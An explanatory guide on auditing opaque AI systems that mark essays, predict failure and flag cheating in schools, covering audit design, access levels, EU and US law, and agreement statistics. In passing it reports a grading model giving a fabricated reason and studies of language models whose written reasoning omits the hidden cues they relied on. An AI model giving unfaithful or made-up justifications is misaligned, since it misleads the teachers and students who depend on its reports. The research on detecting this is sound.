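# Auditing Opaque AI Systems in Schools and Universities

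## What opaque systems decide about students, and what checking them involves

Schools and universities use machine-learning systems to mark essays, predict which students will fail, flag suspected cheating and draft feedback. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that users cannot see how the system gets from a student's work to its output. Teachers, examiners and administrators are still responsible for the results. They can audit a system, which means examining its behaviour across many cases against stated requirements. They can also verify a single output, which means checking whether one result about one student is right.

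A history teacher gets an essay back from a marking tool with 11 out of 20 and a paragraph of reasons. According to the paragraph, the thesis is clear, the middle section narrates events without weighing them, and the conclusion brings in a new claim. The teacher must sign the mark off or change it. Reading the essay will show whether the conclusion does bring in a new claim, which is worth checking because the stated reasons can be false. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that a language model rejected an answer about the hardness of topaz, which had been reworded with synonyms for a robustness test, and gave as its reason that the student had named quartz, a word that did not appear in the answer. Even if the paragraph describes the essay accurately, it doesn't show whether 11 is the right mark or whether the faults it lists affected the mark.

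### Four kinds of system

Automated markers of written work take a student's text, often with the task and a rubric, and return a score. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, trace them back to Project Essay Grade in the 1960s, which relied on hand-built features such as word count. Newer markers typically use deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, although some test providers still prefer models whose features people define. The score may be for practice, or it may go on a school record. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested automated scoring on trial exam essays from two full national cohorts in Estonia. GovTech reported that New Jersey's education department had moved away from having both a machine and a human evaluate each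 piece of writing.

Models that predict failure or dropout use grades, attendance and click records from learning platforms to produce a probability or a risk label. A flagged student may get tutoring or a place at summer school, so a struggling student whom the model misses may go without help. Deep learning is less typical here. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2022) describes decision trees, which sort students by a sequence of yes-or-no rules, as among the most widely used techniques in the field. It also cites a comparison of models that track what students know, in which logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, performed better than deep learning on datasets of moderate size and worse on large ones.

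Tools that detect suspected cheating examine submitted text or, in remote exams, video and keystrokes. They return a similarity report or a suspicion score, which can lead to a misconduct hearing. The text-matching tool Turnitin compares a submission with an archive of documents and shows the matching passages. This doesn't require a deep neural network, and the instructor can read both passages. Webcam monitoring tools and detectors of AI-written text typically do use neural networks. When a detector scores a submission as "probably written by AI", the instructor has no source document to compare it with.

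All language models that draft grades or feedback are deep networks. In the proof-based university course that *When LLMs Help* (2026) describes, two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini each received the problem, the rubric, a sample solution and the student's answer. Each copy picked one rubric item per category, added up the points and wrote feedback, and a third copy chose the better grade and feedback. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model proposes a grade and the instructor remains responsible for it. In the classrooms that *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) followed, many students questioned their scores, especially when friendly comments came with a low grade, and teachers had to step in and explain.

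### How a network turns a student's work into a number

Suppose a very small model predicts whether a student will fail from two facts in a click record, the number of missed deadlines *m* and the number of logins per week *l*. It computes *z* = 0.8*m* − 0.3*l* − 0.5 and converts *z* into a probability of failing with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A student with three missed deadlines and two logins per week gets *z* = 1.3 and *p* of about 0.79. The reasons for the prediction are visible in the sum, where missed deadlines added 2.4 and logins subtracted 0.6.

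A neural network combines many such calculations in layers. Each unit in the first layer forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed curve. The next layer takes those results as its inputs, and this repeats until the last layer returns a number. To mark an essay, the software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists based on other tokens in the text. A network built for scoring converts the final lists into a mark. A general language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the mark is the number it produces where the mark should appear.

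Developers set the weights of a dedicated marker by training it on essays with known marks. They repeatedly run the model, measure its error and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. A general language model's weights come mostly from training to predict the next token in very large bodies of text, so a school that uses one for marking may be relying on a model that nobody trained on its rubric.

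A printout of the weights would not help the history teacher, because no single weight stands for quality of argument. The system uses the same weights to mark every essay, and each one's effect on a mark depends on the values of many others.

Researchers can learn more about how a model scores than a teacher with a printout can, but not the reasons for a score. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 language models, with 130 million to 10.3 billion public weights, on 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese college students. They recorded the networks' activations, the intermediate numbers computed before an output. On the longest writing task, activations at the best layer predicted the human score well, with an average *R*² of 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction. They then looked for a direction in the activations that corresponded to each rubric criterion,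 and shifted the activations along it. On an essay with deliberately damaged grammar, a shift along the grammar direction raised the score, but a shift along another criterion's direction raised it almost as much. Across all the comparisons, the matching direction's effect was larger by 0.0074 score points, less than 2% of the effect.

So these networks contained traces of the criteria, but the traces did not work as separate controls over the score. The networks were base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants, and their scores agreed only modestly with human ones (a median correlation of 0.41). Deployed marking systems may behave differently, but that would need to be checked.

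### Complexity, secrecy and lack of training

The networks in that experiment were opaque because they were complex, even though anyone can download their weights. A simple model can also be opaque if its supplier keeps it secret, as when a school isn't allowed to see the five weighted items that make up a risk score. Many commercial products are both complex and secret.

A user's lack of training is a different problem. *Explainability in machine learning* (2025) sets out three levels of transparency: whether a person could carry out the model's calculation, whether each part of the model has an explanation, and whether a person can understand the procedure that produces the output. Simple linear models can meet all three, while multi-layer networks may meet none. The two-item formula above meets all three, yet a head of year who has never worked with one may still not understand it. Khosravi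 and colleagues observe that people without data training struggle with even simple rule-based algorithms, and that this group includes most students and teachers.

These problems need different remedies. Training helps the head of year, but it doesn't give anyone access to a trade secret, which requires a contract or a legal right of access. Disclosing all of a large network's weights doesn't make the network any less complex.

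### What explanation was expected to do

Khosravi and colleagues published their framework for explainable AI in education in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. They expected explanations to give students and teachers agency by letting them judge how credible a recommendation was before acting on it. They also expected explanations to prompt conversations between teachers and students about a system's output, build general understanding of AI, and make institutions and suppliers more accountable and so more trusted. Most of the educational systems they found used models that were interpretable from the start. Few combined an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards.

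The paper's evidence on what users did with explanations was mixed. In RiPPLE, a learning platform on which students review each other's material, the software flagged weak reviews and explained why. About 35% of the students whose reviews were flagged revised them, and the rest submitted them anyway. A randomised experiment on the same platform found that showing students the system's estimate of their knowledge alongside its recommendations could improve their engagement and their opinion of the system. Neither result shows whether explanations help anyone catch a wrong output. The paper did warn that designers under pressure to explain might give convincing but false explanations, and that simplified explanations could give users a false sense of understanding.

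Language models have made it easy to produce convincing explanations. Hua and colleagues see the models' ability to justify a score in words as an advantage, because they think it offers more transparency than older scoring methods. Whether it does depends on a distinction between two properties of an explanation.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to a person, and faithful if it reports what caused the output. One response in the Taiwanese test material describes a classroom as "the place I learn knowledges about my major". Suppose a marking tool gives this response 4 out of 5 and comments, "one point lost for grammar: *knowledges* should be *knowledge*". Any English teacher would accept this comment, so it is plausible. It is faithful only if the error lowered the score. To check, the teacher can correct the word, submit the response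 again and see whether the mark changes. If it stays at 4, the error alone does not account for the lost point, although a tool that reports only whole marks can hide a small effect.

Suppose the mark does rise to 5 when the student adds two empty sentences. A faithful comment on the original answer would have been "one point lost for length". No teacher would accept that as a reason, but for this purpose it would be more useful than the plausible comment, because it would show that the mark rests on the wrong thing, while the plausible comment would have reassured the teacher.

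A language model's written rationale may not reflect how it reached its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models relied on hidden cues for their answers and omitted those cues from their written reasoning. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) notes that, although such models are increasingly used in education, researchers had not systematically tested the faithfulness of their rationales against established methods for tracing a score to parts of the input.

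Checking whether a system's reasons resemble a human marker's is a poor substitute for such a test. Hua and colleagues compared the rationales of several language models with those of a certified rater on 30 emails by college students learning Chinese. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average similarity was 0.57 when the model and rater gave the same score and 0.62 when their scores differed by a point. In this tiny sample, a rationale more similar to the rater's did not indicate that the scores matched.

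### Audit and verification

If a written explanation cannot show that a mark is correct, someone has to check the mark itself, either by auditing the whole system or by reviewing an individual student's result. In 2025 a technical fault affected the automated scoring of essays in the Massachusetts state tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, got wrong scores. A department spokesperson said the scoring engine works from essays already scored by humans, but did not name the type of model. The system would have easily passed an audit that required faults to affect fewer than 1% of essays.

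A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays. When the district's assistant superintendent re-rated three of the essays, she found that two scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. She gave the third essay six points out of seven, where it had originally received zero. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* page lists up to four points for the development of ideas in grades 3 to 5 and up to three for the conventions of English, so a zero meant that the child had shown no evidence of either.

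Human scorers also rated 10% of the essays as a check. If that 10% was a random sample, roughly 140 of the faulty scores would have been among 75,000 double-marked essays, where they could easily pass for ordinary disagreement between markers. The teacher needed only the essay in front of her to notice a problem, but the state could not have learned from her check how many other scores were wrong.

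The same gap exists for predictions. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) describes a hypothetical warning system that classifies 93% of 1,000 students correctly. It flags 80 students, but 50 of them go on to pass, so only 37.5% of the flags are correct. A teacher deciding whether to send one flagged student to summer school learns little from the 93%, and even the 37.5% is an average over students who may have little in common with this one.

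### Why the right answer is often missing

Both kinds of check need something to compare the output with. For an essay this is usually another person's judgement, and people differ. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers across compulsory units in UK psychology degrees. If the history teacher re-marks the essay and gives it 13, that alone does not show that 11 was wrong.

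*AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) found that machine scores were not interchangeable with teachers' grades even when both used the same rubric. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) sensibly concludes that where human markers agree poorly, a machine's output should be treated as a descriptive aid, not as authoritative.

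Agreement between assessors also doesn't show that a score measures the intended construct, an ability such as historical argument. Corsi and colleagues note that two assessors can give the same mark while weighing entirely different evidence. A marking system that rewards long words will often agree with a good teacher, because strong students tend to use them, but it will mark down a student who argues well in plain language.

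Whether a student cheated is a matter of fact, but it may never be established. A student who denies using a chatbot may or may not be telling the truth, and if a panel finds against the student largely because of the detector's score, its verdict is not evidence that the detector was right.

Auditors can eventually check predictions of failure against recorded outcomes, in the summer for a first-term warning or years later for a dropout prediction. By then the course or the software may have changed. The warning can also alter the outcome it predicts. Suppose a system flags 100 students, of whom 60 would fail without help, and tutoring saves 20 of them. The records will show 40 failures among the 100 flagged students. The 20 rescued students will look like false alarms, so more effective tutoring will make the predictor look less accurate.

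## Setting the scope of an audit and getting access

An audit needs a claim that evidence could prove false. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes auditing as assessing such a claim against evidence, within a stated scope (the system or parts of it being examined) and using criteria for deciding whether the claim holds. A supplier's brochure rarely contains such a claim. For example, "Marks as accurately as an experienced teacher" does not specify the teachers, the task or how far apart two marks must be to count as different.

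### Turning a purchase or a complaint into a test

Suppose a school is thinking of buying the history teacher's marking tool for end-of-year essays, and students need 12 out of 20 to enter the advanced course. The decision at stake is admission to the course. The teacher signs off the marks, and the head of department then admits students from a list without reading the essays, so nobody after the teacher is likely to notice a wrong mark.

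A student whose essay deserves 13 but gets 10 misses the course and may never learn that the mark was wrong. A student whose essay deserves 10 but gets 13 starts a course that may be too hard, but the new teacher can see this within weeks. The school therefore sets a stricter limit on marks that are too low. Before it sees any results, it writes down its requirements:

- Fewer than 2% of essays get a mark more than three points below the one that two history teachers agree on.
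- Fewer than 5% get a mark more than three points above it.
- When the school submits the same essay twice, the two marks differ by no more than one point.

If the tool misses any of these, the school will not use it for admission. The school will also suspend the tool immediately if an essay that answers the question gets a zero, as happened to at least one child in Massachusetts.

The school should check that people could meet the limits it sets for a tool. Even trained examiners don't always agree, so it shouldn't require perfect agreement from the tool. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two examiners mark each essay without seeing each other's marks, and a third steps in when the marks differ by more than 30%. According to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, a third examiner was needed for 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and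 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of 96 appeals in 2024, 60% led to a higher score, although students who appeal are not a random sample.

Complaints also need to be turned into testable claims. Sequeira (2026), in *Schools Spend Billions on AI, But Struggle to Figure Out What's Worth Buying*, relays an account of a middle school teacher piloting an AI tool who noticed that it unfairly penalised or misread English learners. This complaint might become, "When two teachers give the same mark to an English learner's essay and a native speaker's, the tool's marks for the two groups differ by less than half a point on average." The school can then collect essays to test the claim.

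### Who carries the burden of proof

A sample of essays may not settle a claim. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the data would be improbable if the presumption were true. They compare this to a legal presumption because, in both cases, whoever wants to overturn the presumption has to produce the evidence.

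Suppose two teachers re-mark a random sample of 150 essays to test the 2% limit on marks that are far too low. If the school presumes that the tool fails, the tool passes only if they find no such errors. At a true error rate of 2%, the chance of finding none is 0.98^150, or about 5%, while the chance of finding at most one is about 20%. If the school presumes that the tool is sound, it rejects the tool only if they find at least seven errors, because six or more would occur about 8% of the time at a rate of 2%. With one to six errors, the tool therefore fails under the first presumption and passes under the second.

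When a school is buying a system, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the supplier, which has tested the product or should have. Before signing, the school should work out whether it can re-mark enough essays to reach a verdict. If it can't, it can still ask the supplier to pay for more marking.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can test depends on what the supplier makes available. The levels of access below are listed from easiest to hardest to obtain, although a school may have one without those above it.

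| Access | What a school can learn | What it cannot learn from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the supplier claims, and for which ages and tasks | Whether the claims hold for its own students |
| Logged outputs | The spread of marks, sudden changes, and how often teachers overrode the tool | How the tool would have marked a different version of an essay |
| Freedom to submit test inputs | Whether marks change with a student's name, the length of the essay or a second submission | Which part of the system caused a change, and failures that nobody thought to test for |
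| Training and validation data | Whose essays the supplier used, who marked them, and whether test essays were also in the training set | How the current version will mark a new essay |
| Model internals | How the network processes an essay, and which inputs are likely to make it fail | Whether a mark measures quality of argument |

Logs and test inputs show what the tool does, but someone still has to re-mark essays to find out whether its marks are right.

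An organisation that deploys another company's model typically has the logs and prompts but not the weights or training data, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes. A school that uses a finished marking product may have even less, because the supplier writes the prompts and stores the logs. If the product runs on a general language model, the prompts are worth asking for, since an instruction such as "be encouraging" could affect every mark.

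If the marking company rents a language model from a larger company, it may not have access to the model's internals either. In that case, its contract with a school cannot provide access to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced systems decide what access outsiders get, and often let them only submit queries.

### How much can test inputs reveal?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries alone. No auditor can try every input, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. For example, a school that varies only names and spelling won't discover that an essay-scoring tool overrates any essay with a quotation in its first line. Queries also don't show which component of a system produced a result. If an essay gets zero, the school can't tell whether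 the network scored it that way or a filter rejected it for length before it reached the network. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to see a model's weights and activations, as well as what they call outside-the-box information, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Much of their case for weights and activations concerns finding unusual inputs that make a model fail, which requires specialist staff. Their case for documents and data applies more directly to schools. If a supplier reveals that it trained its essay-marking model only on essays by native speakers, a district knows to re-mark non-native speakers' essays first.

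Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always enough, and that an auditor can't learn anything about a developer's intentions or working practices from them. But they argue that every audit should include at least query access, because it lets the auditor observe the system's own behaviour, while unrepresentative training data is only a sign that something may be wrong. Querying also doesn't depend on how the model works, so a school can resubmit the same 150 essays after an update, even if the supplier has switched to a different type of model.

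Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each of these resources improves an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the audited model. The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 simulated classifiers. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap could run from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap can be estimated from the outputs alone.

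Their second task was to catch a dishonest developer who returned the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its accuracy rose by 0.08 on average when it saw the raw score behind the prediction, and by about another 0.11 when it saw all the hidden layers.

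These classifiers took five inputs and learned from synthetic data, and a mark out of 20 contains more information than a yes or no, so the figures do not apply to essay marking. The difference between the tasks probably still holds. A district that wants to compare groups of students should collect more essays before it presses for access to weights. Access to internals matters more if the district suspects that the supplier's demonstration differs from the live product. If it can't get that access, it can make substitution by the supplier harder by submitting test essays through ordinary student accounts and resubmitting essays that the live tool has already marked.

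More access doesn't guarantee a better audit either. In a third task, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types.

### What to ask a supplier for

Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Sequeira that there is "always an asymmetry" between what providers and districts know. Districts also have too many products to examine each one closely. Sequeira cites a report by Instructure, the company behind the learning platform Canvas, which found that districts had access to 3,001 digital tools on average. So districts have to reserve full audits for the tools that affect grades, placement or discipline.

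For those tools, a district should ask for the following before it signs:

- **Version history.** The date and nature of every change to the model, its prompts and its scoring rules, with advance notice of the next one. If the product runs on another company's language model, the supplier should name the exact version.
- **Validation samples.** The essays on which the supplier tested the tool and the human marks for them, or at least a description of the students, the tasks and the markers. The supplier should confirm that it kept these essays out of training.
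- **Results by group.** Error rates for English learners, students with disabilities and other relevant groups, with the number of students in each. A rate that comes from 12 students means little.
- **Known failures.** Tasks, languages and lengths of text for which the tool does not work, and past incidents with the number of students affected.
- **Rights to test and publish.** Permission to submit test inputs, export logs, share both with an outside auditor and publish the findings, including unfavourable ones. The contract should also let the district leave without penalty if the tool misses the stated requirements.

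The vetting that Sequeira describes covers only part of this list. Vendors usually have to sign a data processing agreement, complete a security questionnaire and pass legal and privacy reviews. Allentown, Pennsylvania, requires that the district alone own chat logs, and it bars vendors from selling student data or training models on it. New York City also requires vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do and to make them explainable to families. California districts can use a standard privacy agreement and search a database of vendors that have signed it, so each district doesn't have to negotiate alone. Meeting these privacy terms does not show that a marking tool gives the right marks.

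Some districts test a tool before they commit to it. Sumner County in Tennessee tried Coursemojo, a literacy tool that gives students feedback, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. This kind of pilot leaves the other half as a comparison group, but the comparison is only fair if the district doesn't pick the classrooms of its most enthusiastic teachers.

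A district should keep its own copies of logs and test results, because a right to inspect a supplier's records is of little use once the supplier has closed. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy.

### Could a certificate replace the audit?

An independent certifier could save districts from each having to ask vendors the same questions. Two proposals from 2026 would move in that direction. *TEAS* (Syed, 2026) proposes a "Trusted Educational AI Standard" with four requirements: a system's content must be traceable to authoritative sources, its core knowledge must stay the same from one use to the next, institutions must be able to validate it independently, and it must follow sound teaching methods. Syed, who founded the company Metacog, points out that existing checklists give schools questions to ask vendors but no method for checking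 the answers, and that vendors' rubrics rely on self-assessment.

The criticism is fair, but the standard suits tutoring better than marking, because a tutor's statement about photosynthesis can be traced to a textbook, while no authoritative source lists the right mark for a new essay. Syed ran the reported trial himself and found that a small model with access to reference material did better on the standard's criteria than larger models without it.

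*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) proposes certificates for individual exam questions written by AI. Each certificate records the model version, the prompt, the model's rationale and any human review. A separate classifier estimates which level of thinking the question requires, from simple recall to evaluation. Questions with high confidence, a complete rationale and no bias flags get a green label and go straight into the question bank.

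In a trial with 500 computer science questions, the system labelled 198 green (certified without human review), 215 yellow (for human review) and 87 red. Instructors reviewed 100 of the yellow questions, accepted 38 unchanged, edited 41 and rejected 21. The paper reports no such review of the green questions, so their error rate is unknown. The green label mostly reflects how sure a classifier is about the type of question, which is not evidence that the answer key is correct. The information on each certificate would still be useful to an auditor, and the same kind of record could accompany a mark.

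Neither trial involved an automated marker, and the designers of each scheme ran its trial. For now, a district can use the record-keeping from these proposals but still has to test the tool itself.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, makes some of these disclosures compulsory, but not yet. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A school is usually a deployer. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and four of them concern education:

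- deciding on access or admission to institutions, or assigning people to them;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or can access;
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

Software that marks essays falls under the evaluation of learning outcomes, and a webcam tool for remote exams falls under the monitoring of tests. A detector of AI-written text in homework is harder to place, because the monitoring category covers only behaviour "during tests". The Act also exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision. One example in its recitals is software that checks whether a teacher's finished grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern.

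Providers of high-risk systems will have to supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. They must design the system so that people can interpret its output, override it and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. These duties would cover many of the questions listed above, but the Act gives schools no general right to inspect a model or publish test results.

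The duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that the Omnibus left the Annex III list unchanged. A marker already on the market by December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For systems that public authorities use, the original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A state school that buys a marker in 2027 may therefore wait years for the supplier's legal duties to begin, so it should write those duties into the contract.

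The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Under certain safeguards, providers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the AI Act allowed this only for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the new provision permits such testing but does not require it.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision relies on the output of an Annex III system and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide that predates the Omnibus, notes that the duty falls on the deployer and applies even when a person made the final decision. It is unclear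 whether students can already use this right, because Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed but depends on the high-risk classification, which starts only in December 2027.

A school could arguably comply by telling a student that the tool proposed a mark of 11, that the teacher read the essay and kept that mark, and that the essay's argument was weak. The right gives the student an explanation they can challenge, but it does not guarantee that anyone has tested what drove the model's output.

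The EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in educational institutions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this among nine prohibited practices. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. An exam-monitoring tool that infers anxiety from a student's face is therefore illegal in the EU, however accurate it is. A tool that only records where the student is looking falls under the Act's high-risk rules instead, because it doesn't infer an emotion.

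### United States law and the Houston case

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for schools. The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), applies to institutions that receive federal education funding. It gives parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter higher education, the right to see education records within 45 days. Schools must also respond to reasonable requests to explain what a record means. If a supplier stores a risk score about an identifiable student on the school's behalf, the family can probably ask to see it. FERPA doesn't cover the model's weights, training data or error rates.

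Families can ask a school to correct an inaccurate record and can get a hearing if it refuses. But this procedure covers only recording mistakes. A student who wants to dispute whether an essay deserved its grade would have to use the school's own appeals process.

Sequeira reports that some states regulate student data and the purchase of educational technology, while many offer no recommendations on how districts should contract with vendors. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on high-risk AI that covers decisions about educational enrolment and opportunity, but legislators have since postponed it, so a district there would need to check the current text and start date. Families can also challenge a system on constitutional grounds, as some in Arizona and Kansas have done by suing districts over Gaggle, software that scans students' school accounts for safety threats.

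The best-known constitutional case about a secret score in a school district concerns Houston's use of EVAAS to rate teachers. EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS, estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results. The district used low scores as a ground for ending contracts. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district could not correct an error in one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost extra and might change other teachers' scores.

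In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a public employer must give people a fair chance to contest losing a job in which they have a protected interest, and the teachers had no meaningful way to check their value-added scores. The judge rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. The district settled later that year and agreed not to end a teacher's contract because of a value-added score that the teacher could not independently verify.

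EVAAS was not a deep network, and the obstacle in Houston was largely secrecy. But the decision did not depend on the type of model, so a district could face the same objection if it used a neural network whose results could not be checked. It is less clear how far the reasoning protects students. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court required public schools to tell students the charges and hear their side before suspending them, which would include a suspension for cheating that began with a detector's score. Three years later, in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz*, it held that a dismissal for poor academic work needs no formal hearing. A student contesting an automated essay mark in court would have a weaker case than one suspended by a public university because a detector flagged their work.

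## Checking automated marks against human marking

Two of the school's three requirements for the history marking tool compare its marks with marks that two teachers have agreed on. The school therefore needs essays that two teachers have marked independently. It must also choose its statistics carefully, because the usual ones can look good for a tool that gets many students' results wrong.

### Drawing and marking the sample

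1. Draw essays at random from those that the school's own students wrote for the task in question.
2. Add extra essays to which the tool gave marks near a grade boundary, here 10 to 13 out of 20, and tally them separately.
3. Have two teachers mark every essay, with neither seeing the other's marks or the tool's.
4. Compare the two teachers' marks with each other, and then the tool's marks with each teacher's.
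5. Where the teachers differ, have them agree on a mark, still without seeing the tool's. Count the tool's serious errors against the agreed marks.

The sample has to be local because results on one exam may not carry over to another. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models mark two university exams, one in computer vision and one in machine learning, that human graders had already marked twice. Among the 17 models with weights that anyone can download, how well a model marked one exam was unrelated to how well it marked the other (a rank correlation of −0.07). The weakest model in computer vision tied for best in machine learning.

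The extra essays from near the boundary matter because a one-point error changes admission only there, but they must be left out of the overall error rate. Suppose a fifth of all essays lie near the boundary, and the tool puts 10% of those and 1% of the rest on the wrong side. The overall error rate is 2.8%, but a school that pooled all its sampled essays would report 5.5% if half of them came from near the boundary. Only the random sample can reveal an essay that deserved 13 and got 7, because the tool's own mark places it far from the boundary.

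Teachers who see the tool's mark may adjust their own marks towards it. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (Mikhelson, 2026) describes an exam platform on which the instructor looks at the AI's scores for 15 randomly chosen exchanges with students and marks "Agree" or "Disagree". An instructor who would have given a 3 might well accept a 4 already on the screen. In Texas state tests, by contrast, the people who score some of the written answers do not receive the scoring engine's result (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, 2024).

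With only one teacher, the school could not tell the tool's errors from the teacher's. Even with two teachers, the difference between their marks may not be typical. In the computer vision exam, ten fixed pairs of graders each marked the work of about 57 of the 570 students. The average difference between partners ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points out of 35. A tool that differs from a grader by two points would therefore look good or poor depending on which pair it was compared with.

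### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa is the most common measure of agreement in studies of essay scoring by language models, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). It compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it counts large differences more heavily than small ones. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the formula:

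κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got mark *i* from the human and mark *j* from the machine. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share that would get that pair of marks if the human and machine marks were unrelated, and *N* is the number of possible marks.

Suppose a teacher and a machine each give 100 essays a mark of 0, 1 or 2:

| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Total |
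|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 0** | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| **Human 1** | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| **Human 2** | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Total** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

With three possible marks, the weight is 0 for identical marks, 1/4 for a difference of one point and 1 for a difference of two. The two marks differ by one point on twenty essays and by two points on none, so the observed disagreement is 0.20 × 1/4 = 0.05.

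The expected disagreement comes from the totals. The human gives 25% of essays a mark of 0 and the machine gives 50% a mark of 1, so chance would put 12.5% of essays in the cell for that pair of marks. The four cells where the marks differ by one point add up to 50%, and the two where they differ by two points add up to 12.5%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.50 × 1/4 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.25, and kappa is 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.80.

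Exact agreement, the share of essays with identical marks, is 80%. Adjacent agreement, the share with marks no more than one point apart, is 100%, mostly because the scale is short.

Kappa also depends on how the marks are spread. Suppose two markers each give a mark of 1 to 95 essays and a mark of 2 to the other five, but no essay gets a 2 from both. They agree on 90 of the 100 essays, yet kappa is about −0.05, because markers who assigned marks at random in the same proportions would agree slightly more often. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports adjacent agreement alongside kappa because both the human and the machine scores clustered around their averages.

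### Bias and errors at the pass mark

Suppose the pass mark is 1, and a different machine also makes 20 one-point errors, but always upwards. Ten essays that deserve 0 get 1, and ten that deserve 1 get 2.

| | Errors in both directions | Errors upwards only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean difference (machine minus human) | 0 | +0.2 |
| Students wrongly failed | 5 | 0 |
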